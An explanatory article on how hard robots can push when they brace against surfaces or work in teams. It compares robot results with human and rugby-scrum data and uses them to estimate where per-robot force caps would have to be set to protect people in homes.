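To brace itself, a robot must choose which parts of its body should touch which surfaces. If two hands and two knees can each touch any of nine surfaces or none, there are 10,000 combinations, even before choosing where on each surface to make contact. When the robot has to move through several positions, the choices at each one multiply. Ferrari, Rossini and Ruscelli (2023) describe this as the main difficulty in planning for COMAN+, a humanoid that can use a wall and the floor to stand up. Ruscelli, Parigi and colleagues had the same robot reach a "wall plank", in which its hands and a foot pushing against the wall shared its weight.

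A robot can also brace with parts of its body other than its hands and feet. The planner in *Optimization-based Posture Generation for Whole-body Contact Motion by Contact Point Search* can place contacts anywhere on the robot's surface. It adjusts the joint angles and the contact points together until the surfaces meet. When HRP-2 pushed the shelf with its knees, the planner let the contact point move along the lower leg as the knee bent. The planner took about eight seconds to compute each of the three postures, which is slow for a robot that has to react to a person.

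Once a planner has a posture and a set of contacts, it can calculate how hard the robot can push. It looks for the largest force at the working hand for which:

- every contact presses on its surface and doesn't pull, unless the hand has a grip
- the sideways force at each contact is at most μ times the force pressing that contact onto its surface
- all the forces on the robot, including its weight, cancel out, and so do their torques
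- no joint needs more torque than its motor can supply.

Repeating the calculation in every direction gives the full set of forces that the robot can exert in a given posture, accounting for friction and motor strength together. Adding a contact never makes this set smaller if the posture stays the same, because the robot can always leave the new contact unloaded. But the robot may have to adopt a worse posture to reach the surface.

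Researchers often simplify the torque condition because it depends on the exact posture. In *Control of Humanoid in Multiple Fixed and Moving Unilateral Contacts*, Roux, Samadi and colleagues (2021) replaced the condition with a fixed cap on the force at each contact. Their method calculates where the centre of mass can be without the robot falling or slipping. With four surfaces in contact, the calculation took 175 milliseconds, fast enough to update during a slow push. They used the method on the humanoid HRP-4, which pushed a 12.5 kg box with one hand, applying up to 30 N, while its other contacts stayed in place.

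Roux and colleagues also found that a controller that regulates only the force at the hand won't make the robot lean. To shift its weight forwards, the robot has to ease off the box for a moment, which the controller counts as an error. So they added a separate instruction that moves the centre of mass forwards whenever the measured push is too low.

A robot is sometimes more secure with most of its weight on the more slippery foot. Farnioli, Gabiccini and Bicchi, in *Toward Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation*, calculated the loads that would keep Walk-Man, a 120 kg humanoid, as far as possible from slipping or overloading a contact. When one foot had a friction coefficient of 1 and the other 0.2, the best solution put about 85% of the weight on the slippery foot, because that foot needs a heavy load to get useful grip and the other can hold with little. They also tested the method with one of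 the robot's hands on a wall.

Mahmud, Li and Wang (2026), in *Contact as a Decision Variable*, apply friction and torque limits together when choosing a support. They used a four-legged Unitree Go2 with an arm on its back and a flat plate on its side for leaning. The robot rolled over under a large force at the arm when it had no support, but held the force when it leaned on one.

Their planner rates each support by how much more force the robot could take, how far it could still reach and how freely it could still walk. The force rating takes in pushes and twists in every direction. For three directions in which the robot could take another 100, 100 and 20 N, the formula would be:

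rating = 1 ÷ √(1/100² + 1/100² + 1/20²) = 19 N

A support's rating depends largely on its weakest direction, so a wall that supports a forward push well but lets the robot topple sideways gets a low rating. Across 392 task conditions with nine surfaces to choose from, the planner did better than using the ground alone or always using the same support. It also rejects supports that hold the robot well but get in the way of its task. This is sensible for household work, but the robot may often choose a support that doesn't let it push as hard as possible.

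### A humanoid with one hand on a wall

*Brace Yourself* (Zhang, Lehnert and colleagues, 2026) measured how much bracing adds to a humanoid's pushing force. A Unitree G1 pressed on a rigid vertical surface with one hand while bracing with the other. The target forces ranged from 0 to 80 N in steps of 10 N, at the centre and four corners of a working area. A force counted as usable if the robot held it steadily in at least two of three attempts.

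With the brace, the G1 held up to 60 N at the centre and the two upper corners, and 40 N at the lower corners. Without it, the robot never held more than 13.5 N for a full second. The highest braced force is more than four times that, but the brace may not account for the whole difference because the unbraced robot used a different controller, its built-in leg controller, which kept it upright. In pulling tests by Li and colleagues, an unsupported G1 reached peaks of 78 N with one hand while walking forwards. A controller that made the robot lean effectively would probably have reduced the gap.

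The researchers' simulations give a fairer comparison, because the braced and unbraced controllers had the same design and amount of training. Over 30 training runs of each controller, the braced robot succeeded in 67% of attempts and the unbraced one in 2%. To succeed, a robot had to keep its hand within 5 cm of the target and the force within 10 N on average, so these figures measure control as well as strength.

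The unbraced robot in the simulations leaned forwards but struggled to press gently. Only two of the 30 unbraced controllers learned to stay in contact, and both pressed with more than 21 N when the researchers asked for 8 N. When a robot leans on a wall, the balance of torques determines the total force on its hands. A 35 kg robot whose centre of mass is 16 cm ahead of its centre of pressure, with its hands at 0.9 m, has to press on the wall with about 61 N. One hand alone must supply all of that force, but a second, bracing hand can supply whatever the task doesn't require from the working hand.

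This kind of bracing is very different from having a wall behind the feet. If both hands press on the surface in front, as the forward lean suggests, the feet have to resist both pushes at once, so the brace improves balance and control but not grip. The G1 pressed with at most 17% of its weight, whereas Kroemer and Robinson's men reached more than 300% of theirs. The result shows that bracing can help a humanoid work with one hand, but it gives little indication of how hard the same robot could push with a wall behind it.

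The motors were already under strain at these forces. In early tests, the motor that swings the upper arm forwards and back was always the first in either arm to approach its temperature limit. Zhang, Lehnert and colleagues then trained the controller to avoid loading any one motor heavily.

### What a home offers

Homes have many surfaces that a robot can brace against while pushing. Kroemer and Robinson's figure of 750 N for pushing with the back applies when the wall is parallel to the panel and 60 to 110 cm from it. Many corridors and doorways, and some gaps between kitchen units, are about that wide. A stair riser or a raised threshold can act as a footrest. Subburaman simulated an eight-limbed robot bracing itself in a typical living space, where it chose its own contacts and posture according to the friction and the push required.

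A robot can also grip a door frame or the edge of a worktop, which lets it pull on it as well as push against it. Zhang, Lehnert and colleagues suggest that grasps and hooks would give a robot more ways to support itself, but have not tested either.

Furniture works as a support only until it moves. An 80 kg refrigerator whose feet have a friction coefficient of 0.5 starts to slide when pushed with 392 N. If the 60 kg robot braced against it on a floor with μ = 0.6, the robot could push with up to 745 N, which is its own 353 N of traction plus the refrigerator's 392 N. A light chair would add little. A tall bookcase might tip if the robot leaned on it high up, and a thin partition wall could break. Another robot could also serve as a support, with a similar limit.

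A robot may also brace by accident. If it slides backwards in a small kitchen, its heels may hit a cupboard after half a metre, and it can then push as if it had a footrest. The slip limit therefore protects people only while there is clear floor behind the robot, and a safety engineer can't know where every cupboard will be.

### Joint limits are what remain

When a robot has a firm support behind it at the right height, only its joints and structure limit how hard it can push, not its weight or the floor, unless the support or the object gives way. A 30 kg robot with its back to a wall is no longer limited to the 177 N at which it would slip on a typical dry floor. This is the best argument for capping the motors, because a cap works the same way whether or not the robot is braced.

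The argument holds for a push with the hands when the elbows are well bent. The arm in the earlier example, with its elbow bent at a right angle and capped at 20 N·m, pushes with 94 N whether the robot is on an open floor or has a wall behind it. But bracing makes the straight-arm problem worse, because slipping and tipping no longer limit the push.

Leg force is even harder to limit. The 60 kg robot needs 118 N·m at the knee to stand on one bent leg, and the same torque lets each leg push with 589 N along the line from hip to foot. With both feet against a wall and its back against an object, the robot could push with almost 1,200 N, more than three times its slip limit on a floor with μ = 0.6. That is twice its weight and within the range that Kroemer and Robinson's men reached in braced backward pushes. Capping knee torque enough to lower this force much would make the robot too weak to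 climb stairs.

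## Whether the pushes of several robots add up

A second robot has its own weight, motors and grip on the floor. If it stands beside the first and pushes the same wardrobe in the same direction, the two forces add up. The slip, tipping and joint limits apply to each robot separately, so the combined force can exceed what either robot could exert alone.

Two 30 kg robots that each slip at 177 N on a typical dry floor can together push with up to 353 N, as much as one 60 kg robot. The men in Kroemer and Robinson's study averaged 300 N on linoleum, so a man who could hold his ground against one of these robots would probably slide backwards against two. Forces limited by arm torque add up in the same way. If each robot's arms can push with 100 N, three robots can push with 300 N.

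In practice, a group of robots often pushes with less force than the sum of what its members can exert alone. Summation efficiency is the group's measured force divided by that sum. If three robots can each push with 100 N alone but manage only 240 N together, their summation efficiency is 80%.

### Robots side by side

Rubenstein, Cabrera and colleagues (2013), in *Collective Transport of Complex Objects by Simple Robots*, based a method for moving heavy objects on the full sum. Each robot grips the edge of the object wherever it happens to reach it and drives towards the goal. The object starts to move when:

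N × f > μ × weight of the object

Here N is the number of robots, f is the largest force each can apply, and μ is the friction coefficient under the object. The robots don't communicate, and they need no information about the object's shape, its weight or the number of other robots helping. They only have to sense the direction of the goal.

Moving a 100 kg wardrobe takes 490 N if the coefficient of friction between it and the floor is 0.5. Three 30 kg robots could just manage to move it on a typical dry floor if they leaned far enough to use all their grip. If they stood fairly upright, each would tip at 88 N, and moving the wardrobe would take six robots.

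The model also predicts speed. A robot applies its full force when it is stationary and none at its top speed, so:

speed = top speed × (1 − friction on the object ÷ (N × f))

If the friction on the object equals the combined maximum push of two robots, four robots move it at half their top speed and twenty move it at 90%. Robots that grip the object off-centre may turn it, but Rubenstein and colleagues prove that it turns by at most 180 degrees before it settles and travels straight.

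The researchers tested the model with Kilobots, tiny robots that move on two vibrating motors and steer towards a lamp. The robots sat in rings around the edge of a foam-board shape about 20 cm across, which let them push in any direction. In 45 trials, the researchers varied the shape, its centre of mass, and the robots' positions and number. The shapes followed nearly straight paths to the lamp. In another test, one object needed at least three Kilobots to move, and its speed rose towards 0.55 cm per second as the researchers added more, compared with 0.58 cm per second for an unloaded Kilobot.

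The researchers measured speed, not force, but one of their tests is relevant to whether the robots' pushes add up. They built objects of different sizes, each with a mass of 2.2 grams per robot, and had groups of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 Kilobots move them. All the groups reached about the same speed, which suggests that each robot contributed as much in a large group as in a small one. But if the load was light, a modest loss of push would change the speed too little for the test to detect. For example, if friction took up a tenth of each robot's maximum push, losing a fifth of that push would lower the speed only from 90% to 87.5% of the maximum. The researchers also had 100 Kilobots move an H-shaped object, but only as a demonstration that was not part of the speed measurements.

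Pushes add fully only when they point the same way. A robot that pushes 20 degrees off course still contributes 94% of its force, but at 60 degrees it contributes half, and a robot facing backwards reduces the total. Rubenstein and colleagues observed this with four r-ones, larger wheeled robots. Only one could sense the goal, and the others detected their neighbours' headings by infrared and turned to match them. The object moved slowly until the headings agreed, and slowed again when the researchers twisted the robots out of line.

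Robots are harder to coordinate when they push an object without gripping it. Gong and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which two six-legged robots could not complete a box-pushing task unless they shared their sensor readings. A robot that only presses on a box probably turns it whenever it gets ahead of its partner. Humanoids that push with flat palms would have the same problem. They would also all have to fit behind the object. Three might fit behind a sofa, but hardly more than one behind a refrigerator.

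### People pushing together

In his 1967 study, Fox also had several people push at the same time. According to Kroemer and Robinson, he found that the forces of up to three people add up. A fourth and a fifth person contributed less and less, which Fox attributed to interactions among the pushers.

Kroemer and Robinson give a planning rule for people pushing together. Two people can push twice as hard as one, three can push three times as hard, and each further person adds at most 75% of what they could push alone. On a floor with medium grip, where they put one man's push at 200 N, three men can push with 600 N, four with at most 750 N and five with at most 900 N.

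Crowding is a plausible reason for the loss. The fourth person may have to push at an angle, at an awkward height or with a foot in someone else's way, and human-sized robots would have the same difficulty. Floor grip is an unlikely reason, because each extra person brings their own weight and stands on their own patch of floor.

But people in a group may also try less hard because others are pushing too, which psychologists call social loafing. Motors don't do this, so a group of robots would lose force only through poor timing, direction and position. Fox's finding, as Kroemer and Robinson report it, doesn't show how much of the lost force came from reduced effort. An experimenter could isolate that part by having someone push alone while believing that others were helping.

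### Eight players in a scrum

Researchers have measured how hard larger groups push in rugby. In a scrum, eight players from each team bind together in three rows and push against the other eight. The front row has three players, the second row has two, called locks, and the back row has three. Researchers often replace the opposing team with a scrum machine, a padded frame that measures force.

*Force production during the sustained phase of Rugby scrums* (Martin and Beckham, 2020) reviews 26 studies. Male players above school age generally sustain 1,000 to 2,000 N against a machine when pushing alone and 4,000 to 8,000 N as a full pack. These forces are far higher than those of Kroemer and Robinson's unbraced men. Rugby players push with their shoulders from a low crouch, and many of the tests took place on turf or with blocks behind the players' feet, so these pushes are more like braced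 pushes than pushes on a smooth floor.

In the most direct comparison, Quarrie and Wilson tested players one at a time and then together as packs. The packs averaged 65% of the sum of their players' individual pushes, with a range of 52% to 74%. Under Kroemer and Robinson's rule, eight people could reach up to 84%.

Martin and Beckham attribute the loss to sideways and vertical forces, and to the difficulty of pushing on moving teammates instead of a firm machine. *A review of the biomechanical determinants of rugby scrummaging performance* (Green, Coopoo and colleagues, 2019) also mentions the compression of soft tissue. But in a sustained push, soft tissue passes on the full force once it stops compressing, so compression alone can't explain a lasting loss.

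The loss appears to be greatest at the back. Martin and Beckham estimate that the front row supplies about 45% of the pack's force, the locks 35% and the back row 20%. In tests of amateur men, back-row players pushed about as hard alone as the others did. If all eight players are equally strong and the pack produces 65% of the sum of their individual forces, front-row players deliver about 78% of the force they produce alone, locks 91% and back-row players only 35%. These percentages are rough because the shares for each row come mostly from old tests of school packs.

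This is partly because the flankers, the two outer players of the back row, bind on with only one shoulder and push partly inwards, which steadies the players in front but adds less to the forward push. The back row may also find it easier to hold back without anyone noticing, so the figures don't rule out social loafing. The variation between packs suggests that technique matters, although Martin and Beckham note that nobody has yet found an objective way to measure it.

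Rugby packs push only about half as hard against each other as against a scrum machine. This may be partly because an opposing pack gives way and a machine doesn't. The two packs also press on each other with equal force, so neither can push harder than the other can resist. Even so, the sum of individual pushes helps to predict which pack wins. Martin and Beckham calculate this sum from an experiment with 16 amateurs. It averaged 19,065 N for packs that drove their opponents back about 1.5 m and 17,402 N for the losers.

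### Robots that pull in brief bursts

Robots can also lose force by pulling at different moments. Christensen, Suresh and colleagues (2016), in *Let's All Pull Together*, studied this in teams of very small robots at Stanford University. Science News Explores' *Tiny microrobots team up and move full-size car* describes the three kinds they compared: the Hexbug Nano, a toy that jitters along on 12 bristles; the Hexbug Scarab, a six-legged toy that can walk or run; and the μTug (pronounced "microtug"), which the researchers built themselves. They tested teams of up to 20 Nanos, six Scarabs and six μTugs.

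Six μTugs pulled six times as hard as one. The walking Scarabs shared loads less well, and the running Scarabs and the Nanos shared them badly. In Live Science's *Watch 6 Teensy Robots Pull a 2-Ton Car*, Christensen said that twenty vibrating robots sometimes reached only twice the peak force of one.

Co-author Katie Hahm recorded the tests in her laboratory notes, *Katie's Summer Blog 2015* (2015). The team tied the robots to a force sensor, started them all and removed them one at a time. A single Nano pulled with about 0.5 N, and twenty in a line pulled with 1.2 N. One walking Scarab pulled with about 1 N, and five pulled with 2.5 N.

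In the one second of each recording that Hahm compared, the vibrating robots' force came in very narrow peaks, while the walking robot's peaks were lower but much wider. Narrow peaks from different robots rarely coincide, so they seldom add up.

Suppose that each of twenty robots pulls with 0.5 N for a twentieth of the time, at random moments, and otherwise not at all. On average, one robot is pulling at any moment. Three or more pull together about 8% of the time, and four or more less than 2%. The team's peaks therefore reach about 1.5 N, far below the 10 N they would produce if all twenty pulled at once. This is close to what Hahm measured, although real robots don't switch on and off so cleanly.

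The robots' average forces add up even when their peaks don't coincide. In the example, one robot averages 0.025 N and twenty average 0.5 N, twenty times as much. But a heavy object at rest won't move until the total force exceeds the friction under it, so a team whose peaks never coincide may not move it. Once the object is sliding, the average force matters more. This may help explain how large groups of Kilobots, which also vibrate, could keep their objects moving.

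Hahm also fitted a line to each set of results to find how much each extra robot added, with slopes that appear to be in newtons per robot. An extra Nano added about 0.05 N when the robots pulled in a line and 0.18 N when each had its own string to the sensor. An extra walking Scarab added 0.35 N. She and her colleagues also tried driving the Nanos' motors in step, which should have helped, but each extra robot added only 0.11 N, perhaps because the team had trouble matching the ordinary toy's frequency.

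Science News Explores reports Christensen's estimate that pulling a car would take more than 4,000 Nanos. Hahm's slope for a line of Nanos, 0.047 N per robot, gives a similar number. At that rate, it would take about 4,300 robots to reach 200 N, the force that Engadget's *Six tiny robots can pull a two-ton car* (2016) gives for the μTugs.

### Adhesive feet

The μTug weighs 12 grams and pulls in slow steps. It drives forward on two wheels while letting out a string tied to the load, then squats so that its single, square-shaped foot grips the floor. It reels in the load with a winch, releases its foot and drives forward again. Because each pull lasts much longer than a vibrating robot's, the pulls of a team can overlap. Christensen said that slowing the robots down made them more likely to synchronise and brought "nearly perfect teamwork".

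Hahm noted that the supply voltage also sagged when all the μTugs switched on together, so each one pulled less hard. After her colleague gave each robot its own power supply, the robots together pulled with 72 pounds, or about 320 N. Household robots carry their own batteries, so they would not have this problem.

Six μTugs towed Christensen's 1,800 kg car 12.5 cm in about a minute. If the 200 N reported by Engadget was the force on the car, it was about 1.1% of the car's weight, close to the 1% that the Unitree G1 needed to move its car. Christensen said six μTugs could slide a load of about 135 kg without wheels across glass.

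It is more surprising that such light robots can pull with 200 N at all. A 12-gram robot weighs 0.12 N, so on rubber with a friction coefficient of 1 it would slip at 0.12 N. Live Science reports a peak force of 62 N for the μTug, about 500 times its weight. *MicroTugs*, from Stanford's Biomimetics and Dexterous Manipulation Lab, reports 40 N for the ground robot, more than 300 times its weight.

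The foot achieves this with an adhesive modelled on the feet of geckos. Silicone wedges, each a tenth of a millimetre long, cover the underside of the foot. When the foot rests on the floor, only their tips touch. A sideways pull bends the wedges flat, which greatly increases the area in contact. Weak electrical attractions between the molecules of the foot and the floor then hold the foot there. When the pull stops, the wedges spring back and the foot comes free.

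For an adhesive foot, the slip limit becomes:

slip limit = sideways strength of the bond per unit of area × contact area

Adhesive grip depends on the area of the foot, not the robot's weight. The μTug's foot measures 2.5 cm on each side, so 62 N corresponds to about 10 N per square centimetre. Adhesion suits small robots because weight falls faster than foot area as a robot shrinks. A robot reduced to a tenth of its length has a thousandth of the weight but a hundredth of the foot area. *Micro but mighty* (Christensen, 2016) likewise notes that friction scales badly as robots get smaller.

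By the same figure, a humanoid with 400 square centimetres of adhesive sole would not slip until it pushed with about 4,000 N. The μTugs pulled on smooth surfaces such as glass, though, and a real sole would hold much less on a dusty or uneven floor. The humanoid would also still tip over, because the adhesive doesn't resist the upward pull of a lifting foot. The μTug avoids tipping by pulling on a string close to the floor. Adhesive soles would therefore remove a household robot's slip limit but barely change how hard it could push before tipping.

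### Robots in single file

When three robots line up one behind another, only the front one touches the object. The rear robot pushes on the middle robot's back as hard as the floor pushes forward on the rear robot's feet. The middle and front robots each pass on the force they receive and add their own push. The analysis below is derived from the balance of forces on each robot, not from a test.

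The table shows three of the 60 kg robots from the earlier example on a floor with μ = 0.6. With its hands at 1.0 m, each can add 177 N before it tips.

| Robot | Push from behind | Added by its own feet | Passed forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear | 0 N | 177 N | 177 N |
| Middle | 177 N | 177 N | 353 N |
| Front | 353 N | 177 N | 530 N |

Three robots in a line push with the same total force as three side by side, but all of it passes through the front robot's hands. The line can therefore apply its full force to an object as narrow as one robot.

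The front robot can pass on 530 N without tipping backwards because the push on its back counteracts most of the turning effect of the force on its hands. The robots behind it brace it, like the wall or worktop in the bracing examples, but their own grip and balance limit how hard they can push. The height of the contact also matters. If the rear robot pushed on the middle one at 0.8 m instead of 1.0 m, the middle robot could pass on only 318 N. The front robot does not need good footing, and even on wet tile it can pass on the push of two robots on a dry floor.

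When robots push side by side, each robot's arms carry only its own push, but in single file they also carry the pushes of the robots behind it. With its elbow at a right angle, the capped example arm can hold 94 N, so a pair can hold 188 N. That is enough for the rear robot's 177 N, but the middle and front robots' arms would have to hold 353 N and 530 N, so their elbows begin to fold.

Once the arms start to fold, they keep folding, because an arm gets weaker as it folds. By the earlier formula, each hand can hold only 67 N when its arm has folded completely. The front robot could prevent this by digging in its feet and holding the others back. Otherwise the line closes up until the front robot's chest meets the object and the middle robot's chest meets the front robot's back.

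The force then runs through the robots' bodies. If it enters a robot's back and leaves through its chest at the same height, no joint has to supply torque. If the heights differ, the waist and hips have to supply some, but the arms do not. The cap on the arms, which had limited the whole line to what one pair of bent arms can hold, therefore no longer applies. The line is now limited by the strength of the frames and the combined grip and balance of the three robots.

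Rugby players start in this closed-up position, pushing with their shoulders and holding on to one another with their arms. As the derivation predicts, Green and colleagues report that front-row players feel more force on their shoulders in a pack than alone, because the players behind add to it. When a pack pushes against a scrum machine, its 4,000 to 8,000 N reaches the pads through the three front-row players, or about 1,300 to 2,700 N each. Force builds up in the same way in a crowd pressing towards a barrier.

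The derivation assumes a straight, steady line, and real lines can lose a lot of force. Milburn tested a high-school pack on a scrum machine, starting with the front row and adding the other players in later trials. The front row alone produced 3,290 N and all eight players produced 3,370 N, so the five players behind added only 80 N. The sideways and vertical forces varied widely as players joined, and Martin and Beckham suggest that this pack had trouble staying stable. A line under pressure tends to buckle, and each robot would have to steer well enough to keep it straight.

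Poor timing can also reduce the combined force of robots pushing in a line. *A convoy of magnetic millirobots transports endoscopic instruments for minimally-invasive surgery* (2025) describes tiny robots, driven by a magnetic field, that work together to push or pull an instrument. Stoppers between the robots keep them apart and pass on their force. Two robots reached 1.6 times the maximum force of one, and three reached 1.8 times.

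The researchers attribute the shortfall to variation in the magnetic field along the line, which delays some robots relative to others by up to 24 degrees of each cycle. That delay seems too small to explain the shortfall. If each robot's force followed a sine wave, a 24-degree delay would lower the combined peak of two robots by only about 2%. Either their forces come in much shorter bursts or the line loses force in some other way. The researchers do expect the average force to rise as they add robots, because robots that work in turn push more continuously.

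### Teams of legged robots

Larger legged robots already work in teams, but their forces often point in different directions. *Multi-Quadruped Cooperative Object Transport* (2025) describes four-legged robots that press on a box from opposite sides, lift it and carry it. As the team grew from two to ten robots, the error in its speed fell from 0.1 to 0.02 m/s, and the share of boxes it dropped fell from 5% to less than 1%.

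Adding robots made the carrying more reliable, but robots on opposite sides of the box did not push it harder in any one direction. When two robots press on a box from opposite sides with 100 N each, they squeeze it with 100 N, not 200 N. With two robots on one side and one on the other, the pair together must push no harder than the single robot can push back. Under the learned controller, the pair together applied about the same force as the robot facing them. Larger teams shared the load more evenly.

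In other teams, some robots contribute little or nothing to the pull. *Compliant Control of Quadruped Robots for Assistive Load Carrying* (2025) describes two four-legged robots joined by a rod. One leads by pulling on the rod, and the other senses the force and moves with it. The follower helps carry the load but adds little horizontal force, because it yields to the leader's pull.

In *Collaborative Navigation and Manipulation of a Cable-towed Load by Multiple Quadrupedal Robots* (2022), a team of three robots tows a load on cables. In open space, all three keep their cables taut and share the pull. When one has to walk around an obstacle, it lets its cable go slack and adds no force until it catches up, while the other two keep pulling. The team can therefore use its full force only where there is enough room.

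### An estimate for humanoids

We can roughly estimate how hard several humanoids could push together from the force of one humanoid and the summation efficiencies of other groups, which the next table lists.

| Group | Summation efficiency | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three people | About 100% | Fox, reported by Kroemer and Robinson |
| Five people | At most 90% | Planning rule of Kroemer and Robinson |
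| Eight rugby players on a machine | 65% (range 52–74%) | Martin and Beckham |
| Six μTugs | About 100% | Science News Explores |
| Five walking toy robots | 50% | Katie Hahm |
| Three magnetic robots in a line | 60% | *A convoy of magnetic millirobots transports endoscopic instruments for minimally-invasive surgery* |
| Twenty vibrating toy robots in a line | 12% | Katie Hahm |

In Li and colleagues' tests, the peak pull of a G1 walking forwards averaged 146 N. Three of them would reach 438 N if their peaks coincided, and 219 N if they shared the load as badly as the walking toys. Gong and colleagues point out that a running robot pulls in bursts as its legs hit the ground, so humanoids that jogged or stumbled would do worse. Humanoids that planted their feet and leaned would come closer to the full sum, because steady pushes don't have to be timed to add up.

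Robots could also coordinate better than a rugby pack, because they can share a clock and run the same controller. This would not help much with crowding, which is probably what limits groups of people. But three robots often have room to push side by side.

A moving company checking whether three robots could shift a piano should assume an efficiency well below 100%, but a safety engineer should assume the full sum of their individual pushes, because three people and six μTugs have reached it. An engineer who used the rugby average of 65% would estimate that three G1s can push with at most 285 N, and a well-coordinated team could exceed that by half.

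## What reaches a person, and where a force limit would have to be set

Suppose a household owns several 30 kg humanoids, and both the robots' soles and people's shoes have a friction coefficient of 0.5 on its floor. Each robot weighs 294 N and can push with 147 N before its feet slip. This assumes that the robots lean far enough not to tip and that their motors are strong enough to use all of this grip. The permitted sustained force on a person's chest is 140 N, so even one robot can exceed it, but only by 7 N.

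### A shoving contest

A 75 kg man standing in the middle of the room can push against these robots with about 300 N, the average for the men Kroemer and Robinson tested on linoleum. One robot slides backwards at 147 N, so he can hold it off with about half his strength. Two robots push with 294 N, which is about equal to his own push, so technique would decide the outcome. If he pulls up on one of them with 60 N, he takes that load off its feet and lowers the force at which it slips by 30 N.

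Three robots push with 441 N, and he is pushed back. He still resists with 300 N, so the other 141 N accelerates him and the robots, 165 kg in all, at about 0.86 m/s². Accelerating his own body at that rate takes 64 N, so the robots press on him with about 364 N, 2.6 times the permitted chest force. After one second he has moved back 43 cm. If his back then meets a wall, the steady force rises to the full 441 N, in addition to the brief impact when he hits it.

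A person who braces can resist much more. CCOHS gives 675 N as the most force a worker can exert with the body or feet braced against a firm structure. With his heels against a step, the man might hold off four robots, which push with up to 589 N, but his body would have to bear that force. A person strong enough to overpower a robot is therefore not necessarily safe from it. Even if he holds off only two robots with his hands, each hand takes 147 N, just over the limit for a hand.

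### A wardrobe between the robots and a person

Now suppose the robots are moving a 60 kg wardrobe, and a person is standing behind it with their back to a wall. The friction coefficient under the wardrobe is 0.4, so it takes 235 N to slide. If the wardrobe is 60 cm deep, the robots have to push below a height of about 75 cm, or it will tip towards the person. As it presses on the person, friction still takes up part of the push:

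force on the person = combined push − friction under the wardrobe

The table counts the fourth robot at 75%, following the planning rule for people who push together. The last column is for a wardrobe on felt pads that halve its friction.

| Robots | Combined push | Force on the person, μ = 0.4 | Force on the person, μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147 N | 0 N, wardrobe does not move | 29 N |
| 2 | 294 N | 59 N | 177 N |
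| 3 | 441 N | 206 N | 324 N |
| 4 | 552 N | 316 N | 434 N |

Two robots can move the wardrobe while exerting well under half the permitted chest force on the person. With three robots the force exceeds the limit, and with four it is more than twice the limit, because once the robots have overcome the friction, all the force added by another robot reaches the person.

The side of a wardrobe is flat, so pressure is less of a problem than force. Even if all 316 N acted on 10 square centimetres of skin, the pressure would be 32 N per square centimetre, less than a third of the ISO limit for the face.

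The 59 N from two robots is a steady force, and the first impact could be much larger. If the robots and the wardrobe move as a single 120 kg mass, they must approach at less than about 12 cm/s to keep the impact on a trapped chest below 280 N, the limit for a brief blow. This estimate treats the chest as a spring, as before, and assumes the robots keep pushing.

Stopping the robots may not free the person. The person's compressed chest pushes the wardrobe back, but friction resists with up to 235 N. If three robots pushed the wardrobe against the person, the chest pushes back with only 206 N, so the wardrobe stays in place even if the robots leave. If four did, the wardrobe moves back about 3 mm, until the chest's force has fallen to 235 N. An adult whose arms are free could probably push it off, since Kroemer and Robinson put a man's two-handed push with a wall behind him at 500 N. A child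 might have to wait for the robots to pull the wardrobe away, which they can't do with flat palms.

### What a cap on each robot would do

If the manufacturer caps each robot's push at 140 N, the permitted chest force, a single robot pressing directly on someone's chest stays within the limit. Four robots behind the wardrobe can still push with a combined 525 N without any of them exceeding its cap. Of that, 290 N reaches the person, about twice the permitted force.

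A higher cap of, say, 200 N would not change the forces in the table, because the robots' feet would slip at 147 N, before the cap acted. The cap would matter if each robot had a wall or a step behind it. Four braced robots could then push with 750 N, leaving 515 N on the person. Without a cap, only the strength of their joints would limit them. A cap above the slip limit therefore limits the force a braced robot can put on a person, but it does not act in a level push on an open floor unless the floor has more grip or the robot carries a load.

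A lower cap reduces the force in every case. If each of four robots is capped at 100 N, 140 N reaches the person, which is the permitted chest force. This depends on the friction under the wardrobe. If the wardrobe were on felt pads, 257 N would reach the person, and if the robots were pushing a trolley on good castors, nearly all of their 375 N would.

A safety engineer who doesn't know what the robots will push has to ignore that friction and divide the permitted force by the number of robots. For four robots, the limit per robot is 35 N for the chest, about 28 N for the abdomen and 16 N for the face. This calculation assumes that the robots' forces add up fully, because some groups lose none of their force.

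At 35 N each, the four robots push with only 140 N and can't move the wardrobe. Dividing the cap differently wouldn't help, because any group that can slide this wardrobe can push with at least 235 N, which is too much for a person's chest if the group pushes on something that rolls. Moving heavy furniture therefore requires either a way to detect the person or a rule that keeps people out of the room.

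### How much force household tasks need

Most housework takes much less force than moving a wardrobe. *Hoi!* (Engelbracht, Zurbrügg et al., 2025) recorded people opening and closing 381 doors, drawers and other moving parts, mostly in a furniture showroom, and used a handheld gripper with a force sensor for some of the recordings. *VidForce* (Mohiuddin, Chen et al., 2026) used these recordings to train a system that watches a person open something and predicts how hard a robot's gripper would have to pull. The median peak force in the 48 force recordings used to test the system was 12.7 N.

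They also used a luggage scale to measure the force needed to open several kitchen appliances. In an earlier study, *Improving robot manipulation with data-driven object-centric models of everyday forces*, Jain and Kemp (2013) used a hook with a force sensor at its base to measure forces on doors in six homes and an office. The last column of the table shows how many robots could each exert the force needed for a task without their combined force exceeding 140 N. Where the force is given as a range, the calculation uses the highest value.

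| Task | Force needed | Source | Robots within 140 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a cupboard door (median) | 7.9 N | Mohiuddin and colleagues | 17 |
| Opening a drawer | 9.6–23.2 N | Mohiuddin and colleagues | 6 |
| Opening a refrigerator | 25.5 N | Mohiuddin and colleagues | 5 |
| Opening a freezer drawer | 28.9 N | Mohiuddin and colleagues | 4 |
| Opening a drawer with a catch | 34–39 N | Schweers and Forbes, cited by Mohiuddin and colleagues | 3 |
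| Opening an oven | 47.1 N | Mohiuddin and colleagues | 2 |
| Opening a dishwasher | 49.0 N | Mohiuddin and colleagues | 2 |
| Opening a spring-loaded door | about 60 N | Jain and Kemp | 2 |
| Sliding the 60 kg wardrobe | 235 N | Calculated | None |

With 35 N each, four robots could open cupboards, most drawers and this refrigerator. They could not open the oven, the dishwasher or a spring-loaded door. Appliances differ, so what the robots could open would vary from kitchen to kitchen, but a 35 N cap would prevent some everyday tasks.

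The force needed to open a door depends mostly on the door. Jain and Kemp had two people and two different robots open the same door with a hook, and all four used very similar forces. But only the part of the pull along the handle's path opens the door, and the rest strains the hinges. A robot that pulls in slightly the wrong direction therefore needs some force in reserve.

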